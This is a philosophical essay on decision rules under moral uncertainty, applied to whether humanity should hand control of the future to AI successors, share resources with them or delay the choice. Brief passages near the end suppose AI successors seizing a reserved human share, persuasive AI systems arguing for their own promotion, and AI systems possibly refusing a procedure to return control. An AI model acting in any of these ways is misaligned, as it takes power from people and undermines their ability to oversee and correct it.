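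Totalism is a real example of a high-stakes theory. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, consider a proposal to settle one in a million of the galaxy's planets. Each settlement would last 200,000 years and have a tenth as many people as Earth, with lives half as good, and people alive now would give up a tenth of their quality of life for a century. On totalism, which they call the Total View, the benefit of settling is 100 million times the loss on a theory that counts only people who already exist. Someone who maximises expected value across the two theories should therefore favour settlement if their credence in the Total View is more than about one hundred-millionth of their credence in the rival. Greaves and Ord say that the Total View "overpowers" its rival.

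### Fanaticism

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical when theories or possibilities that the chooser finds very improbable can determine the decision. Most have discussed this as a problem for expected value, but Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, show that maxmin over theories can be fanatical too.

Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning building. It can save a person it sees collapsed in the room on the right, or it can break down a door on the left, behind which there is an even chance of finding four people. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that scores left at −1 and right at −2, and a credence of 0.01 in a theory with an absolute duty to the person in plain sight, which scores left at −10,000 and right at −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot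 goes right, even though the theory it thinks 99 per cent likely favours left. Maxmin over theories also sends it right, because the worst score is −1,000 for right and −10,000 for left.

Szabo and colleagues call a group of theories dominant if it would produce the same ranking on its own as the full set does, while the remaining theories would produce a different one. A rule is fanatical if, whatever the initial theories and options, one can always add a dominant group with a small total credence. If this holds however small the credence, they call the rule Pascalian, after Pascal's Wager. They prove that expected choiceworthiness and maxmin over theories are both Pascalian. In the handover example, the human-centred theory is dominant under maxmin until someone adds the suffering-focused theory, which then becomes dominant.

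Their definition does not count every case in which a minor theory decides the outcome. If two theories with nearly equal credence disagree by exactly the same amount, a third theory with a credence of 0.01 can reasonably break the tie. A rule is at fault when a minor theory can always take it over. Any theory with high enough stakes can take over expected choiceworthiness, whereas only pessimistic theories can take over maxmin. If the robot's theory of absolute duty had scored left at 1,000 and right at 2,000, maxmin would have followed the utilitarian theory and sent the robot left.

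*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines fanaticism more narrowly, as preferring a tiny probability of arbitrarily large value to a guarantee of a modest amount. By this definition, maxmin is about as far from fanatical as a rule can be, since a maxmin chooser would not give up a guaranteed 10 for a gamble that might yield less, however large the prize. Wilkinson argues that avoiding fanaticism has severe drawbacks, such as refusing attractive trade-offs between probability and value and letting rankings depend on remote events that the choice cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Someone convinced by this argument might accept that the high-stakes theory should determine the verdict under expected choiceworthiness. But the argument gives them no reason to accept that the human-centred theory should determine it under maxmin, which refuses all such trade-offs.

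The usual remedies for fanaticism under expected choiceworthiness don't transfer to maxmin. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) examines a remedy that caps how much any score can count, for example with the function 100 × tanh(x/100), which hardly changes small scores but never rises above 100. In Baker's example, a person has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory that scores two acts at 10 and 5, and 0.00001 in a fanatical theory that scores them at 5 and 1,000,000. The expected scores are about 10 and 15, which favours the second act, the one the fanatical theory recommends. With the cap, they are about 9.97 and 5, which favours the first.

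Under the same function, the person in the table who had added the high-stakes theory would again prefer the human-run future. It would be worth about 10, and the handover about 6.8.

Baker has two objections to the ceiling. First, it can hide real differences in stakes. Suppose one act is worth 100,000 on a theory with credence 0.49 and nothing on its rival, while another is worth 10,000 on the rival and nothing on the first theory. The first act seems better, but the ceiling reduces each act's value to about 100 on the theory that favours it, so the second wins by 51 to 49. Second, people may be unsure whether a ceiling is appropriate. If they weigh deciding with and without a ceiling by how much is at stake on each, deciding without one can dominate, which brings the original problem back. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, likewise argues that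 uncertainty about attitudes to risk pushes people towards fanaticism.

For maxmin over theories, a ceiling does nothing at all, because the human-centred theory's 0 stays below every 10.

Szabo and colleagues propose rules that do resist takeover by a single theory. One discards an option's lowest and highest scores, up to a fixed amount of credence at each end, and averages the rest. Another uses the median, the score with no more than half the credence above it and no more than half below. They prove that the median rule is never fanatical. When S1 is certain, the handover's median is 30 for someone with a credence of 0.01 in the human-centred theory, and under this rule they should hand over.

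The median rule can be insensitive to high stakes. If a person has a credence of 0.51 in the human-centred theory and 0.49 in the high-stakes theory, the handover's median value is 0, and the million has no effect. Szabo and colleagues admit that under this rule any theory with more than half the credence makes every other theory irrelevant, whatever the stakes, and they suggest moderate trimming as a compromise. Someone who trims gives up worst-case reasoning, so the compromise does not defend that rule.

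### Excluding the human-centred theory

The simplest reply to the charge is to leave the human-centred theory off the list, but this requires an argument against the theory itself. Leaving it out because it blocks the handover would be choosing theories to fit the conclusion.

Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem of fanaticism, suggested that a person who runs into it may be at fault for having any appreciable credence in a fanatical theory. *Moral Uncertainty* rejects this as overconfident. On the standard understanding, a credence of 0 means being certain that no evidence could ever change one's mind, but it is easy to imagine evidence that should, such as all of a person's intellectual peers coming to accept the theory after long reflection. The book's example is the absolute prohibition on lying, which its three authors think is wrong but which Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe defended,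 at least on some readings. Fewer philosophers have defended the extreme human-centred theory, but the point about evidence applies to it too.

Baker considers a less strict standard, on which people may ignore whatever they know to be false, even if their credence in it is slightly above 0. In the "Pascal's mugger" case, an unarmed man asks for a wallet and promises to use secret powers to provide an astronomical reward in return. People plausibly know that he is lying, so they can ignore the tiny chance that he isn't. Baker doubts that anyone knows that every high-stakes moral theory is false.

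The best case for excluding the human-centred theory is probably that it implies a happy and inventive civilisation of conscious successors is no better than empty space. Many people would say they know this is false, but plenty would say the same about what the consciousness theory implies about S2. Consistently excluding theories on this basis might leave no simple theory on the list.

Excluding the extreme version also leaves more moderate versions in place. On one such theory, the successors' lives are worth 30 when S1 is certain, but the loss of humanity subtracts 22, so the handover scores 8. Maxmin over theories still rejects it. To permit the handover, a maxmin chooser has to rule out every theory on which the loss is greater than 20.

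Baker argues that knowledge needs a margin for error, which makes this hard. If a hall holds exactly fifty people, someone who glances in and judges that there are at least fifty does not know it, because they would have made the same judgement with forty-nine. Similarly, a person who rules out a loss of 21 because it seems too large would probably also have ruled out a loss of 19, which is supposed to stay on the list. Their judgement is too rough to establish where the line falls.

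Greaves and Ord offer a more relaxed test. They agree that it would be absurd to let a theory on which it is very good to set cats on fire for fun determine a decision, since anyone's credence in that theory should be well below one in a million. They compare the Total View to a house fire, which is unlikely but worth insuring against. In their opinion, an honest enquirer should perhaps have at least one per cent credence in the Total View or its close relatives, given the state of the debate.

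Human-centred theories, taken together, seem to belong with house fires, since opposition to replacing humanity is widespread and some serious philosophers have defended versions of it. But the test is designed for expected choiceworthiness, under which a credence of one per cent usually gives a theory little influence. If S1 is certain, such a credence in the human-centred theory lowers the handover's value from 30 to 29.7. Under maxmin over theories, admitting the theory at one per cent is enough to determine the verdict. Maxmin must either exclude a theory or give it a potential veto, and evidence that justifies a small influence does not justify a veto.

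### Limiting credence in it

Maxmin over credences has something in between. Suppose a person's credence in the human-centred theory may be as high as *a*, and every other theory on their list values the handover at *v* or more. The least favourable credences put *a* on the human-centred theory, where the handover is worth 0, and the rest on a theory where it is worth *v*. The worst case is then

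(1 − a) × v,

and since the human-run future is worth 10 on every theory, this is better than 10 only if *a* is below 1 − 10/v.

| Situation | v | Handover permitted if a is below |
|---|---|---|
| Handover barely better on the other theories | 10.5 | 0.05 |
| Midpoint forecast, no fixed credences in the other theories | 18 | 0.44 |
| Any forecast in the set, equal credence in the other three theories | 22 | 0.55 |
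| S1 certain | 30 | 0.67 |
| Handover a hundred times better on the other theories | 1,000 | 0.99 |

This answers the charge in the case where it seemed most serious. When S1 is certain, the human-centred theory blocks the handover only for people who could reasonably be two-thirds confident in it, and those people have some claim to be heard. A lower credence is enough when the handover's advantage on the other theories is small. If it is worth only 10.5 on those theories, a possible credence of one in twenty rules it out, which also seems right for an irreversible choice with little to gain.

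The formula has no solution for someone who also allows every forecast in the credal set and has no fixed credences in the consciousness and complexity theories. For them *v* is only 9, so they would reject the handover even if *a* were 0.

A theory can also regain control of the decision if its score is low enough. Suppose a version of the human-centred theory treats the end of humanity as a catastrophe worth −1,000. With S1 certain, the worst case is now (1 − a) × 30 − 1,000a, so the handover is permitted only if *a* is below about 0.02. If the catastrophe is infinitely bad, any upper limit above zero forbids the handover. Limiting credence therefore prevents a theory from controlling the decision only when its scores are moderate. For theories with more extreme scores, it is no better than expected choiceworthiness.

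*Moral Uncertainty* discusses infinite scores using the case of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is almost sure he should lie, but he has a small credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. If that theory treats lying as infinitely wrong, he maximizes expected choiceworthiness by letting the ten people die.

The book's main reply is that factual uncertainty produces the same problem, as with a small chance of an infinitely good heaven, so both probably have the same solution. Its other replies question the infinite score. Perhaps the absolutist theory only ranks options, without measuring how much better one is than another. Or Doug could match the theories on the badness of the lie instead of the value of a life. If a life has the same value on both theories, the lie is infinitely bad on the absolutist theory. If the lie is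 equally bad on both, a life has only infinitesimal value on the absolutist theory, while the ten lives far outweigh the lie on the utilitarian theory. Doug should lie as long as his credence in utilitarianism matched in this second way is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism.

Someone could treat an absolutist version of the human-centred theory in the same way, matching it with the others on the badness of losing humanity rather than on the value of the successors' lives. A maxmin chooser would have to be stricter than Doug, comparing the highest credence they might have in the absolutist version with the lowest they might have in the second way of matching. If that lowest credence is zero, the method doesn't help.

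Under maxmin over credences, a high-stakes theory that favours the handover is judged by its lowest credence. If the only other theory on the list is the human-centred one, the high-stakes theory prevails when its lowest credence is above 1 in 100,000. If the credal set allows a credence of 0, the theory's promise of a million adds nothing in the worst case. An extreme threat, by contrast, matters whenever its highest credence is above zero. One would expect this asymmetry from a cautious rule, though Greaves and Ord's remark about honest enquirers suggests that few people are entitled to a lower limit of exactly zero for every high-stakes theory.

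### Accepting the veto

Some people will see nothing wrong with the original verdict. They might argue that an irreversible act should be acceptable on every serious view, and that a handover fails this test because it is worthless on one of them. On three of the four theories, keeping humanity in charge would forgo only a possible gain, while on the human-centred theory a handover would lose everything of value.

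This argument has some force, but it doesn't support maxmin over theories in the case that began this section, because a view with a credence of one in a million is hardly a serious one. A defender who limits the rule to serious views must say how much credence makes a view serious, and maxmin over credences already provides that kind of threshold.

The argument also supports a different rule, a veto, under which the handover goes ahead only if it is acceptable on every serious theory, and otherwise the human-run future continues. If the suffering-focused theory is on the list, maxmin favours the handover, whose worst case is −5 against −20 for the human-run future, but the veto still blocks it. This is because the human-run future doesn't have to pass the same test, which it would fail on the suffering-focused theory.

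The obvious reason for the exemption is irreversibility, since declining a handover destroys nothing. But a human-run future can also close off alternatives for good, for instance through a permanent dictatorship, and billions of people and animals would suffer in the meantime with no second chance. The exemption looks weaker to someone who takes their suffering seriously than to someone comparing a decent present with a gamble.

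It is hard to make caution favour one side, even with a narrower safety rule. Alexander Guerrero defends the principle "Don't Know, Don't Kill", which Sepielli describes as the view that people are blameworthy for killing something that might have moral status. It wouldn't clearly forbid the gentle dwindling that Shiller imagines, since nobody would be killed. But it might well forbid deleting AI systems that could be conscious, which would restrict what people could do in a human-run future.

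### The safer opinion in Catholic theology

Catholic theologians argued for more than a century about a closely related rule for what a person may do when experts disagree about whether an act is sinful. They called the opinion that the act is forbidden "safe", because nobody who follows it breaks the law in question, and said the opposite opinion favoured liberty. An opinion was "solidly probable" if its arguments or supporters could win the assent of many prudent people. According to Catholic Answers' *Probabilism* (2019), the prevailing view among the more permissive theologians was that five or six learned and prudent supporters who reached an opinion independently were normally enough to make it solidly probable.

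| System | When a person may follow the opinion that favours liberty |
|---|---|
| Strict tutiorism, or rigorism | Only when it is certain |
| Moderate tutiorism | When it is most probable |
| Probabiliorism | When it is more probable than the safe opinion |
| Aequiprobabilism | When it is about as probable, if the doubt is whether a law exists |
| Probabilism | When it is solidly probable, even if the safe opinion is more probable |
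| Laxism | When it is even slightly probable |

Bartholomew Medina, a Spanish Dominican, set out probabilism in 1577, and most Catholic theologians accepted it for the next several decades. Opposition grew with the Jansenists, a strict movement within the Church. John Sinnich, an Irish theologian at Louvain, held that it was wrong to follow even the most probable opinion in favour of liberty, and Blaise Pascal attacked the probabilists in his *Provincial Letters*. Rome rejected both extremes. Innocent XI condemned laxism in 1679, and in 1680 his officials ordered the Jesuits to let their members defend the more probable opinion in print. On 7 December 1690, under Alexander VIII, the Holy Office condemned Sinnich's proposition, which Catholic Fidelity's *source of catholic dogma 1200-1300* lists among the Jansenist errors.

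Strict tutiorism is the closest historical parallel to the verdict a maxmin chooser must reach because of the human-centred theory. In both, any remaining doubt about an act is enough to forbid it. Connell, in *Rigorism*, explains that strict tutiorism exaggerates a sound maxim, that in doubt one should follow the safer side. He thinks the maxim is right when a person still doubts, at the moment of acting, whether the act is permitted. But a theoretical doubt about the law need not lead to a practical one, because a sound rule for doubtful cases can make a person certain that they may act.

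The moderate form of tutiorism, which allowed people to act on a most probable opinion, escaped formal condemnation, but theologians abandoned it anyway. Connell writes in *Tutiorism* that they did so because it would have put an "intolerable burden" on people and exposed the conscientious to endless anxiety. This is a good objection to a rule for daily life, where doubtful acts come up all the time, but a much weaker one to using the rule for a choice that a civilisation makes only once. The loss from caution about a handover would fall instead on the successors who never existed, and theories differ about whether that is a loss at all.

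Tutiorism also relies on there being a safe opinion. It works when the only doubt is whether an act is forbidden and a person can avoid all risk by not doing it. If it might be wrong to replace humanity and also wrong to prolong the suffering in a human-run future, neither course is safe, and the rule gives no answer. Maxmin over theories gives one, but it needs scores for how bad each wrong would be. The theologians mostly did not use such scores. A late system called compensationism came closest to expected choiceworthiness, since the benefit needed to justify a doubtful act rose with the importance of the law and fell with the probability of the opinion favouring the act. Catholic Answers reports that it won little support.

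The milder systems would treat the handover differently. Under probabilism, a few careful philosophers who defended the handover might be enough to make it permissible, even for people who thought them probably wrong. Probabiliorists would require the case for the handover to be stronger than the case against it. For aequiprobabilists, the answer largely depends on how the doubt is described. They were stricter when the question was whether an existing law had ceased to apply, and then allowed people to follow the opinion favouring liberty only if it was more probable. If someone thinks that people have always had a duty not to let humanity end, and doubts only whether it lapses once worthy successors exist, evenly balanced arguments would not be enough to permit the handover.

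Even the probabilists still required the safer course in some cases. A priest could not normally rely on a merely probable opinion about whether a sacrament was valid, and nobody could rely on uncertain means to an end they were bound to achieve, such as salvation. Nor could anyone use a probable opinion to override another person's established rights. The prevailing view was that someone who had probably, but not certainly, paid a debt still owed at least a part in proportion to the doubt.

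The exception for rights matters most for a handover. If people have an established right to a say in who governs them, then by the probabilists' own standards a merely probable case for succession would not justify overriding it. That conclusion would require no credence in the human-centred theory. Even a consciousness theorist certain that the successors would live better lives could accept it, because it concerns what people may do to one another without consent and leaves open which future would be best.

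## Sharing or delaying the handover

People could keep part of the future and hand the rest over to AI, or put off the decision until they know more.

The economist Charles Manski shows why a middle course can appeal in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009). He imagines a disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. Researchers know that one of two drugs works, but not which, and taking both is fatal. Giving everyone the same drug saves either everyone or no one, while giving each drug to half the people is certain to save half. Manski thinks reasonable people could defend either policy. Someone torn between the human-centred theory and the consciousness theory could likewise divide the future, so that it has some value whichever theory is right.

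### What share each rule leaves to humans

Suppose humans keep a share *h* of the future's resources, AI successors get the rest, and value is proportional to resources. On the example's scores at the midpoint forecast, a divided future is then worth:

- 10h + 18(1 − h) = 18 − 8h on the consciousness and complexity theories
- 10h + 30(1 − h) = 30 − 20h on the preference theory
- 10h on the human-centred theory

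Expected choiceworthiness never favours a compromise here, though it allows one when all the shares score equally. With equal credences, the average is 16.5 − 6.5h, so humans should keep nothing.

Maxmin over theories goes to the other extreme and gives humans everything, because the human-centred score of 10*h* is the lowest at every human share *h* below 1. If every theory is first given the same range, the scores become 1 − *h* on the consciousness, preference and complexity theories and *h* on the human-centred theory. Maxmin then chooses *h* = 1/2, where the lower of these two scores is highest.

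Minimax regret also selects a compromise. Regret, the shortfall from the best available share, is 8h on the consciousness and complexity theories, 20h on the preference theory and 10(1 − h) on the human-centred theory. As h rises, the largest regret falls until 10(1 − h) = 20h, at h = 1/3, and then rises. Its minimum is about 6.7, compared with 10 for a full handover and 20 for keeping everything.

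### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for people who can all gain from a deal but disagree about which deal to make. It selects the deal with the largest product of gains, measured from what each person would get if they failed to agree (the disagreement point). For example, it selects a deal that gives two people gains of 4 each (a product of 16) over one that gives them 2 and 6 (a product of 12).

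The rule that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tested on James's donation is a version of this, with moral theories as the bargainers and credences as powers. Let *a* be the credence in the human-centred theory, and let the disagreement point be each theory's worst outcome. That is 0 on the human-centred theory, which a full handover gives, and 10 on the others, which a fully human-run future gives. The gains are 10h on the human-centred theory, 8(1 − h) on the consciousness and complexity theories, and 20(1 − h) on the preference theory. Multiplying them together with their powers gives

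constant × h^a × (1 − h)^(1 − a),

which is largest when a/h = (1 − a)/(1 − h), so h = a. Someone with a credence of one quarter in each theory would leave humans a quarter of the future.

The 8, 20 and 10 affect only the constant, so the result does not depend on comparing units across theories. It does not depend on comparing levels either, because each gain is a difference within one theory. Splitting a theory into two identical copies, each with half the credence, does not change the result.

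The result does depend on the disagreement point. With equal credences, the human share varies as follows.

| What happens if bargaining fails | Human share |
|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst outcome from the two original options | 25% |
| A lottery picks a theory, with odds equal to the credences, and people follow it | 25% |
| The universe stays empty | 48% |
| Humans keep everything | 100% |
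| The full handover goes ahead | 0% |

A bargainer accepts only deals that are no worse than disagreement. If humans keep everything by default, any handover is a loss on the human-centred theory, so that theory's bargainer can veto it. If the handover goes ahead by default, any human share is a loss on the other three theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen without agreement. They suggest choosing whichever disagreement point makes the method work well, but for the handover that choice nearly determines the answer.

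Merely adding the empty universe to people's options also raises the human share to 48%, because it becomes the worst outcome on every theory. This is awkward, since nobody in the example would choose it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare this to a funder choosing among three sensible grant applications, who should not be swayed by a fourth that proposes injecting rats with random chemicals. They propose ignoring, when setting the disagreement point, any option that another option beats on every theory. This brings the human share back to 25%.

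The method can also be fanatical. Suppose S1 is certain and someone has a credence of 0.99 in the consciousness theory and 0.01 in the human-centred theory. If disagreement would lead to a world of suffering that scores −2,000 on the consciousness theory and 0 on the human-centred theory, the solution gives humans everything. Disagreement is so bad according to the consciousness theory that its bargaining position is very weak.

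Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also worry about what they call the problem of small worlds. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between a utilitarian theory, on which the money matters far more than the killing, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing matters far more. If she applies the method to each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each, and her expected score is 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one decision, she lets the two die and spends the money on reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 on both.

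The handover has the same problem. Suppose the human-centred theory gives 9 points for human control of the solar system and 1 for human control of the distant galaxies, while the consciousness theory gives 1 point for AI control of the solar system and 9 for AI control of the galaxies. With a credence of one half in each theory, bargaining over each region separately divides both in half, and each theory scores 5. Bargaining over them together gives humans the solar system and AI systems the galaxies, and each theory scores 9. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise of this kind, arguing that most people care mainly about what happens near Earth and that distant resources would take a very long time to reach.

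Greaves and Cotton-Barratt initially preferred expected choiceworthiness to the bargaining approach, but in the version published in 2024 they held that the bargaining approach is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Proportional shares and trade

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from a common intuition about charity. Jane is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory. They imagine a representative of each theory who owns that share and can make deals with the others. The proportional division is their disagreement point, and they use Nash's bargaining solution to select a deal only when every representative would gain from one.

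Deals between moral theories matter when spending on each would cancel out. If Jane is evenly divided between a theory that favours more births and one that opposes all births, splitting her money proportionally would fund fertility treatment and contraception equally and achieve nothing by either theory's standards. The representatives of both theories would rather she buy malaria nets, so she should do that.

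The basic handover example leaves nothing to trade, because any change in *h* that helps the human-centred theory hurts the other three. Humans therefore get a share equal to the credence in the human-centred theory. But the consciousness and complexity representatives could trade with each other over their own shares. If each had half the resources and built its own kind of world, the result would score 15 on both theories. Both would prefer to build a world that was conscious and complex together, even if such a world were harder to build and the same resources produced 24 instead of 30.

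In reply to the problem of small worlds, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both of her questions at once, so she should. The rule is sensible for Jenny, but whether people today can decide how the galaxies will be governed depends on whether the decision would bind anyone.

When the choice cannot be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider two extensions. The first is a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the credence in it. The second is to do whatever that lottery would be most likely to select. With a credence of one quarter in each theory, the lottery would give a three-in-four chance of a full handover, and the second extension would make the handover certain. One of the three authors finds the lottery plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive.

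### When a small share is enough

The assumption that value is proportional to resources is least plausible for the human-centred theory, because humanity can continue on a very small part of a galaxy. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* compares giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds that get far more welfare from each unit of resources, and giving humans 0.01 per cent and digital minds the rest. The last option is about 99.99 per cent as good as the best one for a total utilitarian, and may be more than 90 per cent as good as the best one from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make the future so rich.

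Suppose the human-centred score is 10 × h^0.0114, which gives 9 out of 10 at a share of 0.01 per cent and rises slowly to 10. The table compares the resulting shares under equal credences with the earlier ones.

| Rule | Value proportional to resources | Small share nearly enough |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin over theories, common scale | 100% | 100% |
| Maxmin over theories, equal ranges | 50% | 4% |
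| Minimax regret | 33% | 2% |
| Nash solution, worst outcomes | 25% | 0.4% |
| Proportional splitting | 25% | 25% |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 0% | 0.3% |

Maxmin on the common scale still gives humans everything. A very good compromise is available, with scores of about 18, 30, 18 and 9, but maxmin ranks it lower because keeping everything raises the 9 to 10. Its defenders therefore cannot attribute this result to the lack of a compromise.

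Proportional splitting also looks wasteful here, though some of its defenders would accept that. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd objects that the Nash solution penalises theories whose value curve flattens. In his example, a theory that favours global health and has 60 per cent credence gets only about half the money if its value grows with the square root of spending. He sees no reason why a theory's risk aversion should reduce its share. That objection is fair when the curve reflects attitudes to risk, but weaker when it flattens because humans have nearly everything they need. It is hard to defend reserving a quarter of the universe for a theory that gains almost nothing from it. Lloyd's own theory allows representatives to make deals across several decisions, and a human representative might well give up the galaxies in return for firmer guarantees closer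 to home.

Some versions of the human-centred theory make sharing worthless. If what matters is that humans decide the direction of civilisation as a whole, a reserve around one star provides none of that. The score would then be 10 at h = 1 and 0 at any smaller share. Maxmin would still require full human control, but minimax regret would no longer recommend keeping a third. Every share below 1 has a regret of 10 on this theory, so humans might as well keep nothing.

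Bentham's Bulldog compares sharing control, by giving humans a veto over AI decisions, to giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. The comparison assumes that humans and AI systems have the same aim, as the beginner and Carlsen do. A human-centred theorist would want a veto because the AI systems might be extremely good at pursuing a different aim.

### Whether the share would last

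*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* treats dividing the future as easier than maintaining the arrangement once digital minds vastly outnumber people. If every mind had one vote, digital minds would control taxes and property law. If every mind received the same basic income, rapid copying would push the payment below what a human needs to survive. One proposed safeguard is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and to design successors that want the same.

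If the AI successors respect a human share *h* with probability *q* and otherwise take all of it, the share's expected value on the human-centred theory is only 10*hq*. If *q* is one half, humans would have to start with two thirds of the future to match the expected value of a secure one third, the share that minimax regret recommends.

The successors might also have moral reasons for taking the share. On a simple utilitarian view, people ought to transfer everything to beings that would get more welfare from it, so successors who held that view would see the human reserve as a waste. Favouring humans could also conflict with the principle that minds with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Lloyd thinks people should not be bound by their past credences, so a representative's claims shrink when the decision maker loses confidence in the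 theory it represents. If the successors inherited the decision and came to reject the human-centred theory, that theory would have no further claim on the resources under Lloyd's view. To keep their share, humans would need a right to it that does not depend on anyone still finding the theory plausible.

### Waiting for facts

Delaying the handover would sacrifice few physical resources. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, but Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that a year's delay loses only about one part in five billion of what people could ever affect. A thousand-year delay would lose about one part in five million.

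A more serious drawback of waiting is that the opportunity may not return. Let *r* be the probability that waiting permanently rules out a handover and leaves a human-run future. Compared with handing over now at the midpoint forecast, waiting is worse by 8r on the consciousness and complexity theories and by 20r on the preference theory, but better by 10r on the human-centred theory. Bentham's Bulldog is wary of early measures against handover for this reason. People could also mistreat digital minds while they waited.

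Delaying the handover might let people learn whether the successors would be conscious. With the full credal set, a consciousness theorist who uses maxmin values an immediate handover at 9 and refusal at 10. If research could settle the question first, the theorist would hand over only to conscious successors. Under the worst forecast, this plan is worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16. A chance *r* of losing the opportunity to hand over reduces this to 16 − 6*r*, which is still above 10 for any *r* below 1, because losing the opportunity is worth the same as refusing. A preference theorist has nothing to learn from this research and should not wait for it.

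Someone unsure which of the consciousness, preference and complexity theories is right could wait and hand over only if S1 proved true. S1 has a probability of 0.2 throughout the credal set, so waiting is worth 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 on all three theories. Refusal is worth 10, and the lowest value of an immediate handover is 9. Delay is therefore better than both under maxmin across these theories and forecasts.

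Once the human-centred theory is added, maxmin favours permanent refusal instead, because the plan has a 0.2 chance of ending in a handover and so is worth only 8 on that theory. Maxmin over credences can still favour the plan. If the credence in the human-centred theory could be as high as *a*, the plan's lowest expected value is 14 − 6*a*, which beats refusal whenever *a* is below two thirds.

People could also learn by handing over control gradually. Manski points out that if x-pox arrives in two waves, dividing the early patients between the drugs shows which one works, and everyone in the later wave can then receive it. Letting AI systems run some institutions could similarly show whether they keep promises and whether their projects are varied. It would not show whether they are conscious, because nobody can observe consciousness the way a doctor can observe who survived.

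### Waiting for moral agreement

Waiting can help with moral uncertainty only if reflection changes what people have reason to believe, and the change may be too small. When S2 is certain, maxmin over credences rejects the handover if the credence in the consciousness theory could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. A century of argument that raised the lower limit to 0.5 would narrow the range without changing the verdict, because only the upper limit matters. It might also widen the range by producing new theories or better arguments for the consciousness theory.

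Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* lists the value of moral information as an open question for bargaining approaches. Lloyd offers an answer with an example in which an infallible oracle will reveal the true moral theory for a price. Without the oracle, two theories compromise on an option worth 900 to each. With it, people can do whatever is best on the true theory, which is worth 1,000 minus the price. Each theory's representative is certain that the oracle will endorse their own theory, so both will pay any price up to 100.

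Such an oracle would be valuable to someone with equal credences in the four theories. At the midpoint forecast, choosing the best option under the true theory has an expected value of (18 + 30 + 18 + 10) / 4 = 19, compared with 16.5 for handing over at once. Under expected choiceworthiness, waiting for the answer is worthwhile if the chance of losing the opportunity is below about 28 per cent.

Lloyd's assumption also means that maxmin no longer counts against waiting. If the human-centred theory is true, the oracle will confirm it and nobody will hand over, so waiting scores 10 on that theory, the same as permanent refusal. Waiting scores higher on the other three theories, so any sensible tie-break favours it. But people make mistakes in real moral inquiry. If there were a 5 per cent chance that they would wrongly abandon a true human-centred theory and then hand over, waiting would score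 9.5 on that theory and maxmin would rank permanent refusal higher. With that theory on the list, maxmin allows delay only if people could never abandon the theory by mistake.

Disagreement can also disappear without anyone learning anything. Bentham's Bulldog expects values to drift over long periods towards whichever ones spread best, unless someone deliberately guides them. A society might eventually become unanimous because opponents of succession had fewer children than supporters, or because persuasive AI systems had spent a century arguing for their own promotion. Neither would give it a better reason to hand over control than people have now. If a handover does come early, Bentham's Bulldog suggests a legal procedure, like a constitutional convention, by which humans could take control back. That would make an early handover more like an experiment, provided the AI systems obeyed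 the result.
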